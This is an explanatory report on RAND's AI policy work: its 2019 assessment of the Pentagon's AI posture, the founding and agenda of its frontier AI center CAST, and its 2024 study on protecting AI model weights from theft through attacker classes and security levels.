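RAND expected earlier results from enterprise AI because businesses had already tackled many office problems like the Pentagon's. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) gave a forecast in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the study. With steady investment from 2019, enterprise AI could be in use throughout the department within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten, and most operational AI after more than ten. RAND expected some combat systems to arrive sooner, especially in digital fields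 such as electronic warfare.

Some of the reasons for this forecast are weaker now. Large language models learn mostly from unlabeled text, and one model can do many tasks, so the shortage of labeled data and the need to build a system for each use are smaller obstacles than they were. RAND had warned that the dependence on large data sets might not last. Enemy interference, poor communications and the consequences of mistakes are still serious obstacles in combat. RAND admits that its categories are rough. Health records, for instance, count as a low-risk office use, though an error in one could harm a patient.

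### What RAND found

The department's 2018 AI strategy promised to transform everything the department did and put the JAIC at the center of the effort, but it did not say where the department was starting from or how anyone would measure progress. C4ISRNET (2019), a defense technology news site, reported that the Pentagon had no coherent strategy for AI. RAND was less harsh, crediting the department with an ambitious vision but faulting it for giving no way to measure success. Unclear measures had caused the Pentagon problems before. In 1971 its research agency, now called DARPA, funded a five-year, $3 million program to build computers that could understand speech. When researchers demonstrated three systems in 1976, they and the agency could not agree on whether the systems had met the goal, because nobody had fully specified the test. Disappointments like this led to years of reduced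 funding.

The JAIC had far less authority than its task required. Other parts of the department had to coordinate any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year with the JAIC, but it could not direct their spending or stop a program that went against the strategy. It could keep a list of AI projects, but this was difficult because the department had not agreed on how to decide which projects counted as AI. Many people RAND interviewed did not know what the JAIC was for. An industry interviewee said that money is power in the Pentagon, so calling the JAIC the face of military AI without giving it control of budgets sent a confusing message.

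RAND also blamed the JAIC, saying that its mission of spreading AI was too vague to plan around and that it had no five-year plan to explain why it had picked its first projects, such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance. The Army's AI strategy concentrated on combat and the Air Force's on data and basic infrastructure, and neither included measures of progress. A captain co-led the Air Force's AI team, which RAND took as a sign that the service did not intend to centralize the work.

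Data was a more basic weakness. The department often failed to record information because it had little storage, and offices that held data were reluctant to share it, for security reasons or because holding it gave them influence. Different systems could report different values for the same thing. Some records were impossible to interpret, as when an Army database might give the number of tanks at a base without saying whether this meant working tanks, tanks assigned to a unit, or every tank on the site. When contractors processed military data, it was unclear who owned the result. Data had been one of the main obstacles for both Project Maven and the JAIC's maintenance project.

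RAND's most serious technical finding was that testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Engineers check conventional control systems with mathematical proofs, which are hard to apply to large systems, or with simulations, which may leave out something important. For systems that learn from data, they have to check the data as well. Some companies relied on watching a system in use and switching it off if it misbehaved. That only works if people notice the failure early, can tolerate the consequences, and can do without the system for a while. A ship under missile attack might meet none of these conditions.

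The department could not say how many AI specialists it had, because they worked as programmers, engineers, analysts and scientists, and no job category covered them. The Army and the Navy were considering a new specialty for uniformed AI staff, while the Air Force and the Marines were not. Interviewees thought the Pentagon could not match private salaries but could attract people with its mission and interesting problems. Industry interviewees also said that AI specialists expected to change jobs every two to four years, which fits badly with a military career.

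On innovation and adoption, the assessment found that researchers in different military laboratories mostly heard about each other's work through personal contacts, and that the people building AI had little or no regular contact with its future users. It also found that military contracts were slow and expensive for startups to win.

### What became of the recommendations

RAND made eleven recommendations. The first was to give the people in charge of AI enough authority and money for the job, and RAND suggested two ways to do this. One was to give the JAIC power over the services' AI budgets and staff. This would probably have needed a new law, and it went against a 2018 reform in which Congress had deliberately returned power over purchasing to the services. The other would work within existing rules. Each service would have its own central AI office, a council would link these offices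 to the JAIC, and the JAIC's director would present to the department's top leaders at least once a year.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, whose office then housed the JAIC, called the study "a thorough and thoughtful critique", according to Federal News Network. A 2021 memo created a new post, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), to bring data, AI and digital services together. The new office was meant to be "empowered" and have a higher priority in the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. It opened in February 2022, merging the JAIC with the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer and a department-wide data platform called Advana.

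The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, so it had the high-level attention that RAND had found missing. But this did not by itself give the office control over the services' budgets, which was the stronger of RAND's two options.

In 2025 the department moved the office down a level, into the Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts warned this could bury the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, says the move lets it deliver AI faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the under secretary's office is also responsible for developing new AI. RAND had argued that AI would spread only with support "at the highest levels", and had expected the JAIC to stay at the center of the effort for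 ten years or more. By that argument, the 2022 merger was an improvement but the 2025 move was a risk.

RAND's study probably added to the case for a stronger central office, but the evidence doesn't show that it did more than that. The new office addressed problems that RAND had described, and Deasy had promised to take the study into account. But he promised the same for reports by the National Security Commission on AI and the Defense Innovation Board, and the board had proposed a central, well-funded AI organization before RAND began its study. RAND did not propose merging the JAIC with the other offices, and the post of chief data officer already existed when RAND started work.

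Where outsiders can judge them, the other recommendations have had mixed results. RAND wanted the JAIC to write a five-year plan with measures of progress and to concentrate first on enterprise AI. On its website, the CDAO instead describes a mission running "from the boardroom to the battlefield" and lists speed as its first priority. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the CDAO's work on AI strategy, policy, acquisition and development. It found that part of this work was overdue, despite the CDAO's higher place in the department.

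RAND also urged the department to treat data as a critical resource, share more of it, and release some data sets to outside researchers. The 2021 memo put the chief data officer under the CDAO for day-to-day work, though the law required the officer to keep reporting formally through the chief information officer. This brought the leadership of data and AI closer together, but it could not by itself fix the undocumented databases and reluctant data owners that RAND had described at lower levels.

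RAND wanted the JAIC to coordinate a national testing effort with universities and industry, and wanted every AI project to have a testing budget. Outsiders cannot easily check whether projects have these budgets, partly because, as RAND found, it is hard to decide which projects count as AI. Nor can they easily check whether all AI spending is regularly reviewed, as RAND proposed, since even RAND's own review is not public.

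RAND advised the department to let specialists move in and out more easily and talk more openly about their work. The CDAO now emphasizes adapting private companies' AI. If most military AI comes from outside, the department needs fewer people who can build models and more who can test them and negotiate over data.

Congress does not appear to have ordered a second RAND assessment of the department's AI. The 2021 summary restates the 2019 findings without new evidence. RAND's five-year period for enterprise AI ended in 2024, and its period for most mission-support AI runs until 2029.

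## How RAND built a center for frontier AI after 2022

RAND's program on frontier AI began with a change of president, and gifts paid for much of it. Jason Matheny became RAND's sixth president and chief executive on July 5, 2022. He succeeded Michael Rich, who had led the organization since 2011, according to RAND (2022). The trustees chose Matheny from more than 200 candidates.

### Matheny's career before RAND

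Matheny trained as an economist and worked in public health before a worry about viruses led him to national security. He was helping to run an HIV prevention program in India when he heard that scientists had made the polio virus in a test tube, as he recalled in RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), a profile from his first weeks in the job. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it now seemed only a matter of time before someone could rebuild that virus in a basement. Matheny read what he could about biotechnology and risk, then emailed Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had warned about biotechnology early on. Marshall invited him to meet in Washington. In 2007, before he worked for the government, Matheny published a journal article on reducing the risk of human extinction.

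Matheny's first government post was at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He first worked on better ways to detect biological weapons and later ran a division called the Office of Anticipating Surprise. There he oversaw an experiment in which researchers combined predictions of world events from tens of thousands of ordinary people. He concluded that diverse teams get better results. He became IARPA's director in 2015 and, in that job, urged others to take the risks of bioweapons and poorly designed AI more seriously, according to a WIRED profile excerpted in beSpacific's *A National Security Insider Does the Math on the Dangers of AI*. RAND's present program has a forecasting unit and treats AI and biology together, and IARPA probably influenced both.

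Matheny next became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a think tank that studies the risks of AI and other new technologies. This gave him experience starting a research group much like the one he would sponsor at RAND. From 2021 he led White House policy on technology and national security, with posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that he submitted to Congress. He therefore knew people who had worked in those offices and what officials there needed from outside researchers.

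When Matheny arrived at RAND, he named three priorities: making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering what RAND calls Truth Decay, the shrinking role of facts in public life. As an example of a dangerous technology, he said that someone could synthesize a new virus for $100,000, while developing a vaccine costs more than $1 billion, which gives attackers a cost advantage of 10,000 to 1. The comparison is rough, because the $1 billion buys a finished vaccine, while a synthesized virus is still far from a working weapon. But it explains why the program he built includes so much biology. He also said that RAND needed to understand China as deeply as its economists, linguists and political scientists had understood the Soviet Union.

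### A new division with two centers

RAND now has seven research divisions. Four run the federally funded centers, one covers health, and one covers education, employment and infrastructure. The newest, Global and Emerging Risks, studies what RAND calls "consequential challenges to civilization and global security", including AI, biological threats, a changing climate and competition between great powers. It has no single client or traditional policy field.

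The division started with two centers. The Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as AI and biotechnology, change competition between states and the threats they face. Jeff Alstott, its founding director, was in charge by 2023. He had served in the same two White House offices as Matheny and had earlier been a program manager in the intelligence community, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. The biography describes TASP's purpose as "policy R&D on technology competition and risks", which suggests that Alstott wanted to design and test policies as well as comment on them.

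The Meselson Center worked on reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. Its director was Sella Nevo, an information security specialist and the lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights*. The Brookings Institution (2025) listed him by that title for a panel at its April 2025 event on biosafety and pandemics. Nevo came from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning for humanitarian problems, including flood forecasting.

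On October 1, 2025, RAND merged the two centers into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), with Nevo as director. Their subjects had grown together. TASP's remit included biotechnology, and the director of the biological center had written RAND's best-known study of AI security. This overlap explains the merger better than the reason RAND gave in the newsletter announcing it, which was to unite policy analysis with technical expertise. Both centers already had some of each.

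The same newsletter describes a study that fits neither old center neatly. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 1,100 AI tools for biology, picked out 57 of the most advanced, and rated 13 of those as high priorities for reducing risk. This work needs a biologist to judge what a tool could help someone make, a machine learning specialist to judge how well it works, and a policy analyst to say what a government could do about it, given that many of the riskiest tools are already free to download. Putting these people in one center makes sense, though RAND could also have got them to work together without a merger.

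### What CAST studies

RAND lists eight research areas for the center:

- AI security covers protecting frontier AI from theft and attack, and assessing what AI can do in cyber operations.
- AIxBio covers the risks where AI and biotechnology meet. It includes Canary, a project to test AI models that RAND runs with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.
- Bioresilience covers early detection of new pathogens, and ways to protect essential workers and services during an outbreak.
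- Mirror biology covers how to avoid creating "mirror life", a possible form of life made from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants.
- Compute covers how much computing power frontier AI needs and how governments could use it as a tool of policy.
- AI and energy covers the electricity that AI will need.
- Technology policy and governance covers writing and criticizing specific legal and policy options.
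- AI analysts covers building AI systems that do the center's own research.

Three of the eight are about biology, and two of those do not depend on AI at all, so CAST's work is broader than its reputation as an AI center suggests. One bioresilience study, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, considered how a country could protect itself from three imagined pathogens before it had a vaccine: one that spreads very fast between people, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that grows in the environment and threatens plants and animals too. For the first two, RAND's researchers recommended larger stocks of respirators and air cleaning systems, and networks that can detect pathogens not specified in advance. For the third, they had no ready answer beyond more research on sealed shelters where people could live for a long time.

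A RAND study by Arciniegas Rueda and six colleagues examined what stops the US power grid from growing quickly enough to supply data centers by 2030. They identified 66 barriers from the literature and discussions with experts, and sorted them into slow permits, costly procedures for connecting new plants, underused transmission lines, and a lack of supplementary power sources. They estimated that removing these barriers could free between 92 and 297 gigawatts. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, so the estimate supports the claim that large gains are possible better than it supports any particular plan.

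CAST hires its own researchers and also draws on others throughout RAND, which makes its size hard to state. Arciniegas Rueda, for example, leads its energy work but is a senior economist in the education, employment and infrastructure division, according to RAND's *Our Experts*. RAND's *Staff* lists eight people in the center's leadership. Besides Nevo, four lead research: Bill Zito on AI policy, Henry Willis on biorisk and resilience, Erich Devendorf on AI security, and Steph Guerra on AIxBio. The other three handle operations, including one responsible for talent and one for people, events and finance.

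### Fellows, residents and engineers

Training people is a large part of CAST's purpose. TASP had already run a fellowship to develop "new generations of policy analysts and implementors", according to the listing *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, and CAST continued it on much the same terms. Anyone from an undergraduate to a mid-career professional can apply. Fellows do research in the center's areas with a RAND expert as mentor, full-time or part-time, usually for six months, and may renew for up to three years. Those in the United States receive between $40,000 and $200,000 plus help with health insurance. These terms come from *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a listing on a website of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to look for the most useful ways to do good. An AI system wrote the listing's summary, so the exact figures may be wrong.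 The listing's presence on that website does show that the center recruits from the movement.

Fellows must be able to obtain a government security clearance. Although the center relies heavily on donors, this rule suggests that RAND expects at least some fellows to handle government information or move on to government jobs. The rule also excludes many foreign researchers, in a field where a large share of the technical talent comes from abroad.

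RAND also hires specialists for longer fixed terms, which it calls residencies. One biosecurity resident evaluates AI tools for biology for two years, with a possible third. *Biosecurity Research Resident*, a related advertisement, is for a job running the biological part of an AI evaluation team. An AI security resident develops models of how attackers might target AI systems and writes software to test what AI can do in cyberattacks. RAND has also advertised for AI security and biosecurity engineers. According to her biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one senior engineer, Allison Berke, has a doctorate in bioengineering and also directs a program on biological and chemical weapons at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California. These hires allow the center to run experiments, whereas RAND's 2018 nuclear study relied on workshops to find out what AI might do.

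Degree programs are a third route into this work. The RAND School of Public Policy has added master's degrees in technology policy and national security policy to its older doctorate, and its students can work with CAST. Graduate students from other schools can work on short projects as summer associates, according to RAND's *Educational Opportunities*.

### The "AI analysts" project

The most unusual item on the center's list is developing AI analysts "to perform RAND CAST's research at machine speed and scale". RAND has published less about this item than about any other, describing it in a single sentence. The wording implies that the systems would do the research themselves, which is more ambitious than having researchers use a chatbot to search the literature or write code. RAND is also encouraging new methods more generally. Its 2026 advertisements for leaders of the division list promoting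 the use of "cutting-edge" technologies as one of their duties.

There are good reasons to try this. AI policy changes fast, and a two-year study may describe models that nobody uses anymore. A center that builds such systems would also learn firsthand what they can and cannot do, which would help it advise governments about them.

The difficulty is review, because RAND's reputation depends on experts reading drafts closely and questioning their assumptions, and those experts would not read AI-written drafts any faster. If AI analysts produced ten times as many studies, RAND would have to find more reviewers, publish a smaller share of the studies, or check them less carefully. Policy research is also harder to verify than a program or a mathematical proof, because there is often no test that a wrong recommendation would fail. And the center would be relying on the same kind of model whose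 risks it assesses, so its research could inherit any blind spot about AI that the models shared.

### How CAST differs from a contract-funded unit

CAST has much more freedom than RAND had in its study of the Pentagon's AI, where the sponsor and congressional aides set the limits of the research. RAND says much of the center's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors", so its staff can study a subject such as mirror life before any agency asks about it, and publish what they find.

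The Global and Emerging Risks Research Division relies largely on donors, so its head has to raise money from them. When RAND advertised for a new head in early 2026 (*Vice President and Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*), it wanted a "proven track record" of raising philanthropic money and expected the person to lead the division's dealings with donors. The National Security Research Division, which works mainly for defense agencies, also got a new director in 2026, Anu Narayanan. RAND (2026) described her job as shaping the division's priorities, expanding its work and providing analysis "to government sponsors". She also has to bring in money, but mainly from agencies.

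CAST also works harder to reach officials because it has to find its own audience, while a sponsor will normally read a study it has ordered. One CAST job, research lead for AI security policy, involves leading contact with the White House, regulators and foreign governments, turning technical conclusions into recommendations, and organizing briefings and roundtables. RAND says it does not advocate for specific policies, and briefing officials on research is an ordinary part of its work. Still, explaining a recommendation is harder to distinguish from promoting it when the same center chose the question, answered it and arranged the meeting.

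Nevo thinks the center's value comes from its position between groups that seldom talk to one another. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, a RAND interview from July 2026, he said that CAST understands the technical side of AI and biotechnology and has credibility with the national security community. This is believable given its founders' careers. He also called CAST "pivotal" to US policy and to security at AI companies, though he was judging a center he directs.

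Much of CAST's research differs from contract work, but not all of it does, and the division's leaders have revenue targets and must develop business along with RAND's other divisions. RAND's clients in fiscal 2025 included the State Department's envoy for critical and emerging technology and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, so federal agencies pay for research on these subjects too.

### The division's other units

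The Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, led by Joel Predd, studies how AGI would affect relations between states. Predd coauthored the paper on the five hard problems that AGI poses for national security with Mitre. The center is separate from CAST and works mostly on strategy, while CAST has engineers and biologists who test systems. Their subjects overlap because a government that wants to be first to AGI must also stop rivals from stealing it.

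The RAND China Research Center, under Jude Blanchette, comes closest to providing the expertise on a rival power that Matheny called for in 2022. The division also has an initiative on Taiwan and chairs in China policy studies, Korea, Israel, Russia and Eurasia, and strategy and diplomacy. Miranda Priebe directs a Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy. RAND named a Center for Climate and Energy Futures in its 2026 job advertisements, but the division's list of center directors does not include that center.

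RAND calls two units "method centers" because they develop ways of working that the others can use. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, led by Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo, works on predicting events. Matheny's large IARPA experiment was in the same field, and was based on the idea that many people's estimates, properly combined, are more accurate than a single expert's. The Pardee Center, under Nidhi Kalra, works on choices where nobody can give trustworthy probabilities, and looks for policies that would turn out tolerably in many different futures. Forecasting works best on questions that will be resolved soon, because forecasters can then see how accurate they were and improve. It is much less useful for judging whether AGI will destabilize the world in twenty years, and the Pardee Center's approach is probably safer for that question.

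The division has no single view on how alarmed to be about AI. In July 2025 its deputy director, Matan Chorev, and Predd published *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) on the *Foreign Affairs* website, about how to plan for a geopolitical crisis caused by technology. A few months later, Mitre, then head of the division, and three colleagues published "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The six ways included a shift in the balance of power, preventive attacks by a state that fears falling behind, and bad advice from AI systems. They concluded that none was likely to set off a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons still discourage aggression. The two articles are compatible, since it can be sensible to plan for an improbable outcome, but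 reading only one would give a misleading idea of what RAND's researchers believe.

### New leaders and job cuts

Mitre left the division on January 12, 2026, to become RAND's senior vice president and chief research officer. He leads all of RAND's research in the United States, sets its priorities and is responsible for its quality standards, according to RAND (2026). Before RAND, he spent more than a decade at the Defense Department, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy and later advised the deputy secretary on data and AI. His promotion put someone from the emerging-technology program in charge of the contract-funded research as well.

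RAND announced in *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) that Chorev would succeed him, with the appointment effective March 12. Chorev had joined RAND a year earlier, after serving as the second-ranking official on the secretary of state's policy planning staff. RAND chose him less than six weeks after it began reviewing applications on February 2. By the end of March it was also looking for an associate director, who would spend half the time on management and half on research, according to RAND's *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*.

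These changes followed layoffs in October 2025, when RAND cut 192 jobs worldwide, including 73 of roughly 800 in Santa Monica (Casuso 2025, *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*). The Santa Monica cuts covered 43 job titles and included seven policy analysts, five policy researchers, five behavioral or social scientists and three engineers. A spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, called the decision "difficult but necessary" and said that RAND was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier and that client work was continuing without interruption.

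Other accounts gave higher numbers. Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce* suggested that the total might exceed 260, but that was a guess based on RAND's 2023 headcount of 2,396, and Rawitch's figure is more reliable. RAND now puts its staff at nearly 2,000, which would be about 400 fewer than in 2023 and roughly twice the number laid off. If both headcounts include the same kinds of employee, many others must have left without being replaced.

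Casuso's article does not break down the layoffs by research center, so it is unclear whether the frontier AI program lost anyone. The article also mentions no canceled contract, although RAND depends heavily on federal agencies and is exposed to changes in their budgets. The program did keep recruiting. RAND's advertisements for residents and engineers at CAST use the name the center took on October 1, 2025, three weeks before the layoffs, so RAND was hiring technical specialists for it around the time of the layoffs or soon afterward.

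## Protecting model weights from theft

CAST's work on AI security grew out of a study that predates the center. Matheny co-wrote the 2023 interim version with four others but was not an author of the final one, which RAND announced on May 30, 2024, in its newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). The final version, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), describes who might steal a frontier model, which methods each kind of thief could use, and what a company would have to do to stop them. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Policymakers and AI companies had already been discussing how well developers should protect their models, but they had no shared way to describe how well protected a model was.

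### Why weights and not other secrets

An AI company has other secrets too, such as its training data, its code and its model architecture, the structure of the model before training. Nevo and colleagues picked the weights partly because they are the product of everything the developer spent on computing power, data and research. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights.

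Weights are also easier to defend than the architecture or training data. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many people in the company need to know it. Developers often collect their training data from public sources or buy it, so competitors can get much of it too. Weights fill terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file because they can use the model through an interface that returns only answers.

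The study covers only what companies can do and leaves out sabotage, the misuse of a model by its paying customers, and the question of which models are worth protecting. By 2024 a second leading model, from the French company Mistral, had arguably leaked permanently, as Meta's had the year before.

### How the team gathered its evidence

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 18 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies: eight senior security staff, six other senior staff and four former employees. The others were six government specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. These are sensible people to ask, but some would have to work under strict rules and others earn their living from security.

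Dan Lahav, the only one of the 2024 study's six authors from outside RAND, worked at Pattern Labs, according to the study. Irregular's web page about the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, names him as the chief executive of Irregular, a security company. Such a company could gain if labs took the study's advice to hire skilled outsiders to attack their systems, but outside testing is ordinary practice in computer security, so the advice would not look strange coming from anyone else.

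The team listed 38 methods of attack. It kept a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts said it had been used in cases unknown to the public. The methods fall into nine categories. Four of these, with 15 methods in total, cover ordinary computer security: running unauthorized code, stealing logins, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. Another category covers attacks specific to AI, including attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. The remaining four cover hard-to-reach data and networks, physical break-ins, suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting or pressuring people.

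The experts mostly agreed about ordinary computer attacks and weaker attackers. They differed much more about spies, suppliers, physical access and what states can do. On AI-specific methods, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the most dangerous attackers. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. This is a good reason to think that known cases understate the threat, but readers cannot check the experts' accounts.

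### Five classes of attacker

The study sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC), using the people, time and money behind a single operation. The budgets are upper limits.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with some professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | No tools or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own tools, no access |
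| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less skill and money but real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

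Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes describe operations, not countries, so the same intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. According to Nevo and colleagues, the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The step from OC3 to OC4 is larger than the tenfold difference in budget suggests, because a criminal group cannot buy the legal powers of a state.

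The experts then helped to score each method for each class from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with basic defenses. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not the odds of losing them. By these scores, an amateur has at least a 20% chance with ten of the 38 methods, and an OC4 operation has at least a 60% chance with 18. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the team describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average, so small differences between scores mean little.

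### What each security level adds

The team assigned each defense to the lowest security level at which the matching attacker would have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method the defense blocks. Each level also includes all the defenses from the levels below it. The team then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. An appendix to the study describes the measures in detail (RAND, 2024).

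SL1 should stop amateurs. A company at this level keeps its weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, encrypts them, logs who opens them, requires a second proof of identity at login, and installs software updates within two weeks. Nevo and colleagues advise companies at this level to buy established security products, because homemade ones are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them.

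SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. The weights stay on servers, not laptops, and the company prevents stray copies or searches its network for them. Staff who work with sensitive systems log in with physical security keys. The security team tests employees with fake phishing emails, an accredited outside firm tests the defenses, and a qualified team is on call at all hours. SL2 does not cover dishonest employees, although they are one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

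SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, and even people authorized to use the weights can no longer read them directly. A company can enforce this by giving them only narrow functions that the security team has checked, by limiting how much data can leave the server, or by keeping the weights in a guarded room with no outside connections, where people can use them freely but cannot carry electronics in or out.

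Limiting how much data can leave a server helps protect model weights because the files are so large. In RAND's example, researchers can upload any code to the server, but the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Researchers may need more data than this, so RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte each and a fixed number of accounts, such as 50. A single dishonest researcher would then need more than 80 years to copy a terabyte.

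However, the useful part of a model may be much smaller than the file. Models still perform well with only four bits per weight, and a fraction of some models might be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a thief needs less than a tenth of the file. If the thief needs 100 gigabytes, one dishonest researcher would take about eight years to steal it, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would take two months. The quota protects much better against a lone insider than against someone with many stolen logins, and it may stop working if small models become dangerous.

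SL3 also limits access, which RAND sets at 100 people for flexible use under a data limit, 50 for the guarded room, and 20 for making copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Employees with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. An elite outside red team gets the source code and an employee's login. The company's own security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. The company also needs two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight.

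SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies. At the most critical points, the company no longer relies on software or general-purpose machines. Special hardware limits how much data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights while a processor is using them. The company also vets its investors, tests the integrity of some employees, and lets its security team refuse requests from other departments. Nevo and colleagues expect SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it.

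SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the company is serving customers, and nobody enters the room where they are kept unsupervised. The company makes its own hardware and software or gets them from extremely reliable suppliers. It also protects the people who handle sensitive material, as well as the material itself.

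In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent priorities that frontier companies had not yet fully carried out:

- planning for a full range of thieves;
- keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems;
- cutting the number of people with access;
- hardening the interfaces to the weights;
- running an insider threat program;
- building several layers of defense;
- hiring advanced outside red teams;
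- adopting confidential computing.

*Securing AI Model Weights* estimated that a determined company could adopt most of its priority measures in about a year, though confidential computing would be harder. Most of these measures belong to SL3. The report judged SL5 impossible at the time, at least for a model connected to the internet. The missing technology might take five years to develop, until about 2029, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

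### A lab at SL3 against a state operation

Suppose a lab has carried out every SL3 measure and an intelligence service runs an OC4 operation against it, with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million.

The lab installs critical security updates on employees' devices within two days, which fixes the flaws that software makers know about. But an agency at this level probably has a supply of flaws that the makers don't know about. The study scores this ability 2 for syndicates and 4 for OC4. The lab's best protection is its second layer of defense, which should hold if an unknown flaw defeats the first. SL4 calls for four layers because an agency with many such flaws might get through two.

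The lab is in a better position against bribery and extortion. The study scores these at 4 for both syndicates and OC4 operations, so the insider program at SL3 already has to deal with attempts about as likely to succeed as those of an OC4 operation. The lab is less ready for a rival state that gets its own agent hired or uses influence over the organization. Those methods score 1 for syndicates and 3 for OC4. Background checks may catch some planted applicants, but vetting investors starts only at SL4. The score for listening in on communications also rises, from 2 for syndicates to 4 for OC4. Eight of the 38 methods score 1 for syndicates and higher for an OC4 operation, and a lab at SL3 has no particular reason to guard against them.

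Now suppose that the intruders reach a server that holds the weights. If the limit on outgoing data still works, they will get very little. At SL3 that limit can be a piece of software, though, and intruders who control the machine may be able to turn it off. SL4 puts the limit in hardware. The SL3 lab may still notice the theft, since it monitors traffic for unusual volumes and plants fake copies of the weights that set off an alarm when someone opens them. (Many experts think such decoys are useless.)

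The study does not estimate the chance that this operation succeeds, because its scores assume a target at SL1. Even a 5% chance per operation would be serious, since 20 independent attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one theft. Some of the experts thought that the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement matters more in practice than any single item on the lists, because a lab that accepts the first view will see SL4 as a waste of money.

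### Who uses the scale

RAND designed its security levels to fit policies that AI companies were already writing, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2023. These policies tie safety measures to what a model can do and often specify which attackers the company should be able to keep out. Nevo and colleagues thought the policies lacked a concrete plan for keeping those attackers out, so the levels provide one.

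Such policies have since become common. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Twenty had promised to, 16 of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Information security is one of the protections these policies cover. METR also refers to guidance under the EU AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. The act leaves open what counts as adequate, and a scale like RAND's is one way to decide.

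A company's published policy can show which attackers it plans for, but outsiders cannot see whether its defenses would work. The policy therefore doesn't establish that the company has reached a given security level. RAND is cautiously favorable about the labs' security at the lowest levels and says little about the higher ones. In 2024, many of its experts believed that companies already had much of what SL1 and SL2 require. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures for protecting ideas, which build on the same levels. These are impressions from people who know the industry, not inspection results.

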